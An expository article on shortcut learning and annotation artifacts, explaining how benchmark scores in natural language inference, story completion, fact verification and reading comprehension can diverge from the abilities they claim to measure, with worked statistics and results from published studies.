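# Shortcut learning and annotation artifacts: how benchmarks come apart from the abilities they are meant to measure

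## What a benchmark claims to measure, and how a model can pass it another way

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a decision rule, called a shortcut, that scores well on data like its training data but fails in cases where the ability being tested would succeed. A shortcut relies on a cue, which is any feature of an item that predicts the right answer. Grass can be a cue for cows, for example, because most photographs of cows also contain grass. Some cues reflect how the world is arranged. Others are annotation artifacts, which are traces that people or programs leave in a dataset when they write or label its items. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A model can use either kind of cue to score high on a benchmark without having the intended capability, which is the ability the benchmark's makers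 meant the score to reflect.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the benchmark format to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared competitions in speech recognition and machine translation. The organisers published a labelled training set, competitors built systems from it, and a referee scored every system the same way. The tasks were narrow and practical, so the main thing to check was whether the test resembled the work people wanted done. Later benchmarks used the same format for much vaguer targets, such as "language understanding", which makes that check much harder.

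### From an ability to a score

Nobody can observe reasoning or understanding directly, so benchmark makers measure something they can count instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates this process into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the reference exactly. The score then serves as an operational definition of mathematical reasoning, which means it defines the concept by the procedure that measures it.

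Operational definitions come from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Taken literally, this makes every method of measurement automatically valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, because the method is the whole meaning of the concept. Shortcuts could not exist on that reading. If "object recognition" meant only accuracy on a particular image collection, any rule that reached that accuracy would recognise objects, whatever part of the picture it used. Psychologists came to treat operational definitions more loosely, as partial and provisional. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding without denying that hunger was also a feeling. A rat might then go unfed for hours and not be hungry, which would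 show the experimenter that the measure was imperfect. Complaints about shortcuts depend on this looser reading, because they assume that a term like "object recognition" means more than a benchmark score.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score represents what it claims to represent. The sample may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) reports similar problems in tests of programming agents. For example, FrontierCode uses the label "coding capability" for producing code that is fit to merge into a project, which is only part of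 software engineering.

Raji and colleagues argue that researchers often go further and treat a dataset as the definition of a field's central task. Their main examples are ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers then make claims about general vision or general language understanding that are broader than anything the designers set out to test. Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they object to the claim of generality.

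### What a test set can establish

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) points out that a task can exist as a description in words and as a set of examples, and that the two may not match. In natural language inference, the task as described is to decide whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. As a set of examples, the task is a dataset such as SNLI (2015), for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is paired with the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and labelled entailment. The classifiers of that period received only the sentence pairs and their labels, without the description.

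Researchers usually split such a collection at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. The test set is called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") because its items come from the same source as the training items and in the same way. The split guards against rote memory, since a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. Interpreting the score also requires a floor to compare it with. Guessing among three labels gives a chance level of one third, and a majority-class baseline, which always answers with the most common label, gets 34.3% on SNLI. A model that scores well above that floor has learned something predictive, but the i.i.d. score doesn't show what. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reached 67.0% with a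 simple classifier that was not given the premise.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show how this can happen with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when they broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned where stars and moons appear.

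The authors sort decision rules into four nested sets:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails immediately, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit: they depend on quirks of the particular training pictures and fail on new ones from the same source.
3. Rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. In the toy problem there are at least three of them. A model can go by location, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by shape.
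4. The intended solution, here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data.

Let *P* be the distribution that produces both training and test pictures, and let A_P(*f*) be the probability that rule *f* labels a picture from *P* correctly. If the shape rule *f* and the location rule *g* give the same answer on every picture that *P* can produce, then A_P(*f*) = A_P(*g*), and testing on more pictures from *P* will never distinguish them. But on a distribution *Q* in which location is independent of shape and the two classes are equally common, A_Q(*f*) = 1 and A_Q(*g*) = 1/2.

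The network arguably made no mistake, since nothing in its training pictures favoured shape over location. Geirhos and colleagues largely accept this. They write that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging, although people usually have firm expectations. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what someone wanted the model to learn. The shortcuts available also depend on the model. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken the location shortcut.

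*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes shortcut learning for robot controllers that receive an instruction and a camera image. The instruction specifies a task *T*, the image contains relevant visual information *U* and an irrelevant cue *Z*, and the controller chooses an action *A*. The task and cue are correlated in training, so their mutual information is positive, I_train(*T*; *Z*) > 0. The intended policy is π(*A* | *U*, *T*), while the shortcut policy, π(*A* | *U*, *Z*), uses the cue instead of the instruction. To test which policy a controller follows, the experimenters pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another. They count a shortcut only when the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. This restriction is sensible, since a robot may fail on unfamiliar data simply because the data are harder.

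*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that scale removes the problem seen in the toy network. It identified and validated 124 distinct misleading patterns in questions about real images, as a test for large vision-language models. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with unseen patterns but lowered their overall performance.

Psychologists met the same problem in Clever Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and an official commission found no trickery in 1904. Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right with the questioner in view and 2 of 35 without. He was responding to small changes in posture and expression that questioners unknowingly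 made as he reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them. The exhibitions could not have revealed this, since they always had a visible questioner who knew the answer. Critics have noticed a gap in Pfungst's case, because he never managed to make Hans answer wrongly by giving the signals on purpose.

### A cue, its use and an inflated score

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that many datasets contain annotation artifacts, that trained models exploit them, and that the artifacts inflate performance. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one.

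Researchers can check whether a dataset contains a cue without training a model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) count a feature *a* as correlated with a label *y* when P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*). In MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. But the definition is broad enough to include features that are good evidence for a label. Gururangan and colleagues observe, for example, that "animal" in a hypothesis often reflects a real inference from "dog".

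Experiments can test whether a given model uses the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model make minimal edits that removed a feature while keeping the relation between the sentences, and had a second model check the edits. They then measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that feature fell. Of ten candidate features in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, on six. On sentiment data, the procedure found no feature that the classifier exploited. These results depend on the checking model correctly judging whether the edits preserved the meaning, but the difference between two classifiers with the same training data is evidence that a cue's presence in the data does not determine whether a model uses it.

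*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows this with planted cues. The experimenters trained an agent that could call a search engine or run Python code, and inserted marker strings into either its factual questions or its mathematics problems, with the same degree of imbalance in both cases. Search-related markers later raised unnecessary searches on mathematics problems by up to 39.2 points. Code-related markers changed unnecessary Python calls by less than one point on the main factual test, though one marker changed them by 3.8 points on another factual test.

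The remaining conclusion, that the score is inflated, is a claim about how the model would have scored without the cue. Suppose a three-way test has 1,000 items and a cue reveals 600 of the answers. A model that follows the cue and guesses the rest can expect 600 + 400/3, or about 733, correct answers. Another model might ignore the cue and get 733 right by inference. A third might use the cue but be able to solve most of those items without it, so its score would be only slightly inflated even though it took a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues call inflation a corollary of the other two conclusions, but it requires a further premise, that the model would fail many of the same items if the cue were missing.

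Where that evidence is lacking, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result, a default they adapt from a maxim about animal behaviour. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model has the ability. It does not establish that the ability is absent, and they say explicitly that neural networks may acquire such abilities.

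### Wrong labels and leaked items

A benchmark can also mislead because some of its labels are wrong, but annotation artifacts can exist even when every label is correct. Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that each answer is correct, from validating it, which means arguing that the items represent the task. Accurate descriptions of giraffe photographs would pass verification but would still be a poor sample of image description in general. Similarly, if the answer to a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures were yes exactly when the question mentioned a giraffe, every label could be right and a model could score perfectly without the pictures. Annotation artifacts are faults of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues note that they make no particular example incorrect; the problem is that the sample is skewed. Correcting labels one by one would therefore not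 remove them.

A model can also score well because it saw the test questions, or close variants of them, during training. This is called contamination, and fresh questions from the same source help to distinguish it from a shortcut. A model that memorised answers should do worse on them, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut should still do well, because the new questions contain the same cue. Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly on new questions similar to those of GSM8K, and they consider contamination the likely cause. A benchmark can have both faults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats contamination, gaming and annotator error as threats to reliability and keeps construct validity as a separate question. This seems right, because uncontaminated items with correct labels can still measure the wrong thing.

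### How a fixed benchmark can drift

People may say that a benchmark has drifted away from the ability it is meant to measure, even though its items have stayed the same for years. In that case, either the gap between the two or what people know about it has changed.

Sometimes the gap exists from a benchmark's first day but is discovered late. Crowd workers had left their clues in SNLI before its release in 2015, but Gururangan and colleagues did not publish their result until 2018. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, has a similar history. Its designers wanted to avoid the shortcuts that the open-ended Turing test permits. According to Geirhos and colleagues, researchers examined it closely only after language models began to do suspiciously well, and found more possible shortcuts than the designers had envisaged.

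The gap between score and ability can also widen without bad faith, as Bean and colleagues describe. When many teams work to improve on one benchmark, they develop techniques that suit that benchmark in particular, much as repeated use of a validation set (the data on which developers compare versions of a model) leads to overfitting. Each team keeps the changes that raise the score, but can't tell from the score alone which changes improve the ability and which fit peculiarities of the benchmark's items.

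Researchers can try to tell whether a gap between score and ability was there from the start and only noticed later, or grew over time, by running old systems on a new test that lacks the suspected cue. If the earliest systems already score much lower on the new test than on the original benchmark, the gap was there from the start. If they score about the same on both and the drop grows with later systems, optimisation against the score is the more likely explanation.

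## Clues that crowd workers leave in natural language inference data

SNLI contained its cues from the start because they came from how people wrote its sentences. Besides entailment and contradiction, it has a third label, neutral, for hypotheses that could be true or false given the premise. "Some men are playing a sport" is an entailment because its premise describes a soccer game. "A man is driving down a lonely road" contradicts its premise, in which a race car starts up in front of a crowd. The labels describe the relation between two sentences, so a system that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than guess.

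### Collecting SNLI and MultiNLI

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI because earlier collections were too small to train neural networks. The best-known ones had fewer than a thousand examples each. SICK had 4,500 training pairs, but its makers had generated part of it automatically, which introduced some spurious patterns. Bowman and colleagues wanted people to write the sentences instead.

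The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the captions without the photos. For each caption they wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. Workers therefore knew the label of each hypothesis before writing it. They were free to write what they liked, with no minimum length, and their hypotheses averaged 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises.

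Bowman and colleagues then gave about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each, who chose a label without knowing the original one. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's own for 91.2%. Agreement was high, but the checkers always saw both sentences, so the check could not show whether the label could be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

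Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* because they were worried that SNLI covered only simple visual scenes and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on it. They took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, producing about 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training set, so researchers can test a model on a "matched" set from those genres and a "mismatched" set from the other five. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, reached 86.7% on SNLI but only about 72% on MultiNLI.

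The mismatched set tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text. It is a much weaker test of whether the model relies on cues from the writing task. Williams and colleagues used five versions of the prompt to suit the genres, but workers still wrote one hypothesis per label, so the habits the task encouraged could carry over from one genre to the next.

Williams and colleagues found that 48% of their own development pairs containing negation were labeled contradiction, compared with about a third of pairs overall. Their models also did slightly better on the pairs with negation, and the researchers suggested that the models might be using negation to predict contradiction.

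### What the instructions encouraged

Gururangan and colleagues traced several cues to strategies that let workers write quickly. One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, which leaves out who they are. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker wrote that the woman is selling sticks "to help provide for her family", a purpose that the premise neither states nor rules out. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

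Crowd workers use the same strategies throughout the dataset. Entailments contain generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which can safely replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses add adjectives, superlatives and reasons. Contradictions contain words like "nobody" and "no", or say that someone is sleeping, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs show dogs.

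Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The pair about dogs in a field and animals outdoors comes from the SNLI instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers to write similar sentences. The sample entailment leaves out the number of dogs and contains two of the words that later marked entailments. The sample neutral sentence includes a purpose clause, with puppies running "to catch a stick".

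This is plausible, but they did not vary the example, and most people may write the same sentences first anyway. Priming also can't explain all of the cues. The sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation, yet negation became one of the strongest signs of contradiction in the data. Asking workers for a definitely false sentence seems to be enough to produce negation.

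### Measuring how much a word gives away

Two simple statistics express the link between a word and a label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used the conditional probability of a label *l* given that the hypothesis contains a word *w*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

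PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ p(*w*, *l*) / (p(*w*) × p(*l*)) ]

Suppose, with invented counts, that a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses in three equal classes. The word "not" appears in 600 of them, and 480 of those are contradictions. Then p(contradiction | not) = 480/600 = 0.8. The joint probability of the word and the label is 480/30,000 = 0.016, and their separate probabilities are 0.02 and 1/3. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate ones is 0.016 / (0.02 × 1/3) = 2.4, so the PMI is ln 2.4, or about 0.88. Contradictions are therefore 2.4 times as common among hypotheses with "not" as in the whole dataset. A word unrelated to the label would have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero.

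A word can have a high PMI and still have little effect on the overall score. In this example, a model that answered "contradiction" whenever "not" appeared would get 480 of the 600 items right, while guessing would get 200. The extra 280 correct answers would raise accuracy on all 30,000 items by less than one percentage point. Real cue words are similarly rare. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. A classifier that does well without the premise must therefore combine many small cues.

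Rare words can look like strong clues by chance, because a word that occurs once always has p(*l* | *w*) = 1 for some label. Poliak and colleagues listed only words that occurred at least five times. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. If "not" were split 480, 60 and 60 among the labels in the invented dataset, adding 100 to each count would lower p(contradiction | "not") from 0.8 to 580/900, or 0.64. For a word that occurred five times, always in contradictions, the probability would fall from 1 to 105/305, or 0.34, which is close to chance.

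Some clues are combinations of words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for short patterns of words, with gaps allowed. They found that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions, and that 99.7% of those containing "tall human" were neutral. A classifier that used only such patterns reached 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single-word clues.

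### Scores without the premise

A partial-input baseline is a model scored with a necessary part of each item removed. In natural language inference, the usual version is the hypothesis-only baseline, which is given the hypothesis but not the premise. Gururangan and colleagues built theirs with fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs, and it reached 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set, against 35.4% for always choosing the most common label, and 52.3% against 35.2% on the mismatched set. The similar scores suggest that the cues survive a change of genre.

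To find out how much models given both sentences depended on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They labeled the items that fastText got right without the premise Easy, and the rest Hard. They then trained three high-performing two-sentence models on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
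|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

On both benchmarks, every model is over 20 points more accurate on the Easy items than on the rest. This gap is better evidence than Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that the models' success comes mostly from the Easy items. Their conclusion is true, but Easy items also make up most of the SNLI test. They account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, and would account for 67% if the model were equally accurate on both parts.

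The gap between the overall and Hard scores is difficult to interpret because the Hard items are those that a particular classifier got wrong, so they include many whose cues suggest the wrong label. They probably also include a disproportionate number of items with wrong or debatable labels, since a classifier is likely to miss those. The Hard score may therefore understate how well a model could do on items without cues, while the overall score overstates it. Deleting the Easy items would not solve this, because it can create new cues.

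The Hard scores also show that these models were doing more than fastText, which gets every Hard item wrong because the Hard set consists of the items it misclassified. DIIN got 72.7% of the Hard items in SNLI right, which would be hard to do without using the premise.

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, tested more directly whether models use the premise. He first made his own version of the split with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies together the evidence from individual words. It scored 63.3% on SNLI hypotheses alone. He then took two trained LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence word by word, and replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for "unknown word".

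With blank premises, one network's accuracy on the easier items fell from 87.8% to 66.0%, and the other's from 90.1% to 56.7%. On the harder items, both fell to about a third. Tsuchiya concludes that on the easier items the networks were predicting labels from the hypothesis rather than doing inference. Their accuracy on those items stayed well above chance without the premise, which shows that they had learned the cues. But the drops of 22 and 33 points suggest that the premise also mattered, although some of the drop may have occurred because the networks had never been trained on blank premises.

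Later models narrowed the gap between easy and hard items but did not close it. Liu and colleagues split SNLI more strictly, so that every strong pattern in the hypothesis points to the right label in the easy items and to a wrong label in the hard ones. InferSent, a 2017 model, scored 97.2% on the easy items and 58.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

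### Ten datasets, and four where the baseline gained nothing

Poliak and colleagues asked whether the problem was peculiar to SNLI and MultiNLI. They adapted InferSent to use only hypotheses and trained it on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the hypotheses were produced. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a premise and a label. In judged datasets, the makers paired sentences automatically, and people then labeled the pairs. Recast datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks. The scores below are percentages on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which is scored on the matched development set.

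| Group | Dataset | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.4 |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
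| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but not on SICK, MPE, ADD-1 and DPR. The relative gains were largest on the elicited datasets, which fits the idea that people leave cues when they write sentences to match a given label. But Poliak and colleagues are cautious about attributing the gains to how the datasets were built, since they found no general trend across the groups.

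The results on SPR are a reason for caution. Nobody was asked to write its hypotheses, yet it shows a gain of 21 points, and the baseline beat the best published result. Each hypothesis states that someone or something in an event had a certain property, as in "Experts were sentient". A model can often judge these statements from what it has learned about the noun, since experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the data, but SPR is still a poor test of inference from a premise.

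FN+ has a different kind of cue, bad grammar, which is a sign of non-entailment. Its makers produced hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise for a possible paraphrase, and some of the bad swaps gave sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues examined 200 hypotheses by hand. Of the 50 that the baseline had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

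Dataset size also complicates the comparison. All four datasets with no gain have at most 10,000 pairs, while the other six have 25,000 or more, so the baseline may have had too few examples to learn from in the small ones. Tsuchiya's comparison of SICK and SNLI has the same weakness. He too found no gain on SICK, where Naive Bayes and always guessing the most common label both scored 56.7%. Both datasets draw on Flickr30k captions and have a similar vocabulary, but SICK's makers derived their sentences using hand-crafted rules. Tsuchiya suggests that this may explain the difference, but SNLI also has more than a hundred times as many training pairs. Training the same classifier on a random 4,500 pairs from SNLI would help to separate the two explanations.

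A null result for this baseline also does not rule out other cues. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work finding that negation and word overlap between the two sentences were highly predictive of the labels in SICK. A model given only one of the sentences cannot detect overlap. HANS, a challenge set from 2019, tests for shortcuts based on overlap.

### Right and wrong endings to a story

Crowd workers also leave clues in other kinds of datasets when they write text to fit a given label. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) designed the Story Cloze Test, presented in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, to measure whether a system understands how everyday events lead to one another. The system gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings.

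*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes the careful safeguards against shortcuts in the Story Cloze Task. The same worker wrote both endings to a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the correct one. Each ending had to make sense on its own. Other workers rated the completed stories, and nine baseline systems scored close to chance.

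Even so, people wrote the two kinds of ending differently. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, averaging 8.47 words against 8.75, and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Right endings were more enthusiastic and had more exclamation marks. Schwartz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sentence length and on short sequences of words and characters. It classified single endings correctly 64.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it could compare a story's two endings, it chose the right one 72.4% of the time without using any of the story's first four sentences, 2.3 points below the best published result. A neural language model that did use the story, and was trained on about 100,000 others, reached 67.7%.

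The official training stories have no wrong endings, so a classifier could not learn from them how right and wrong endings differ. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained theirs on the development set, which has only 3,366 endings. Their result shows that a few thousand examples can be enough to expose a cue, which is relevant to SICK and the other small datasets. The lack of a gain on SICK may therefore be partly due to its rule-based sentences, and not only to its size. However, the story task has two labels and SICK has three, and two labels are easier to learn.

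### Language models given the same instructions

Dataset makers increasingly use language models as a cheap replacement for crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b the original SNLI instructions, including the example with the dogs, and had them write new hypotheses for about a third of the training premises. They then trained a BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier on each set.

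The classifier scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. The models reused a few stock phrases. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions, and Mistral likewise repeated "sitting on a bench". Some of the words that most strongly indicated the label, including "outdoors" and "couch", came from the example in the instructions.

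GPT-4's labels were nonetheless very accurate. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. The GPT-4 dataset had the most accurate labels even though its clues revealed the most answers, so a check of label quality alone would have favoured it.

The models also seem to have used some of the same strategies as people. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on unseen human ones. Perhaps the instructions lead any writer to the same easy solutions, or the models may have been trained on SNLI and learned its patterns. Proebsting and Poliak could rule out wholesale copying, since the models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones, but they couldn't examine the training data. All three models date from 2023, and later ones might write more varied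 sentences, though the instructions don't call for variety.

### Evidence that is missing or merely insufficient

Fact verification is close to natural language inference, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The labels are usually "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Here too, classifiers can partly solve FEVER, a large fact verification benchmark built on Wikipedia, from the claim alone.

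Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, looked for cues in the evidence instead. For items labelled "not enough information", a benchmark's makers may leave the evidence field empty, insert an unrelated passage, or choose a passage on the topic that doesn't settle the claim. All three fit the label, but a model can recognise an empty field without weighing any evidence.

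Qiu and colleagues built several versions of SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, varying only how they made the items that lack enough evidence to judge a claim. They measured performance on these items with F1, which combines the share of them that a model finds with how often it is right when it uses their label. A DeBERTa classifier trained on items with a placeholder in place of evidence got a perfect F1 score on test items of the same kind, but zero on test items with related but insufficient evidence. The result was the same for two other classifiers and for all five random starting points.

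Related passages sometimes settle a claim, so Qiu and colleagues had two people check the difficult items for this. On 54 items that passed, the placeholder-trained model never answered "not enough information". It mostly answered "supported", apparently treating a passage on the same subject as proof. Training on unrelated passages raised the share it labeled correctly to only 22%, which suggests that the model had learned to detect a change of topic. Training on a mixture of all the constructions raised the share to 92%.

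A larger language model had the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B caught 96% of the same items before any further training, partly because it used the label too often. After training on placeholder items, it caught about 1%. The model could handle the difficult cases at first, but its answers no longer showed that ability after it was trained on data with an easier way to get the label right.

The placeholder condition is deliberately extreme. It shows what a model will learn from such items but does not measure how many of them existing benchmarks contain. Qiu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers record how they constructed each "not enough information" item and report a separate score for each method, because an average could hide complete failure on the items that require judging the evidence.

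## Reading comprehension questions that need little reading

Natural language inference models could often guess a label from clues left by the people who wrote the sentences. Reading comprehension benchmarks, which ask a model to find the answer to a question in a passage, have a different weakness. Even when the question is clear, the answer is correct and the passage is necessary, the model may only need to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) found that in most of the datasets it examined, a high proportion of the answers were in that sentence.

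### Missing names in news stories

Early reading comprehension datasets with human-written questions covered only hundreds of documents, too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) generated questions automatically from the few bullet points that summarise each article on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. A program replaced one name in a bullet point with a placeholder and made the missing name the answer. This gave about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 880,000 from the Daily Mail.

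Hermann and colleagues anticipated one shortcut, answering from background knowledge. A model trained on enough Daily Mail headlines can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without the article. They therefore replaced every name with an arbitrary marker, such as "ent212", and reshuffled the markers each time a model processed the item. Since background knowledge no longer helped, they concluded that performance on the two datasets "truly measures reading comprehension capability". They also thought most questions required several sentences of the article.

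Hiding the names forces a model to use the article, but a model can use an article without understanding it. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 of the CNN questions to see what each one required, and counted how many their own neural network got right.

| What the question requires | Questions | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
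| Finding the same words next to a name in the article | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using partial clues, such as a few shared words | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would help: the program confused the names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 | 1 |

Only two questions needed more than one sentence. The last two rows are a separate problem, because even a careful reader couldn't be confident of any answer to those 25 questions. The program had to work out which expressions referred to the same person, and it sometimes failed. In one of Hermann and colleagues' examples, Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge have different markers, so a model that chose the wrong one lost the point.

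Chen and colleagues concluded that no model was likely to score much above 75% on CNN, except by lucky guesses. Their network had already reached 73.6%, about ten points more than the best network from 2015, and five of their networks combined scored 77.6%. The 75% limit is a rough estimate because it is based on a sample of 100 questions, and the true share of unanswerable questions could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

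They also built a much simpler classifier, which ranked the names in an article by features such as how often each one occurred and whether the words beside it matched those beside the placeholder. It scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than any of the 2015 neural networks. Removing the feature for matching neighbouring words lowered its accuracy most. But the largest group of questions required recognising a paraphrase, which is a real part of reading, and the neural network answered 39 of those 41 questions correctly, compared with 32 for the classifier. The benchmark therefore measured some ability with language, but a narrower one than Hermann and colleagues had claimed.

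### Sentences that almost answer the question

The best-known benchmark of the next few years had human-written questions. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, and *R* is the share of the right answer's words that the model gave, then

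F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model gives "quarterback John Elway", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage.

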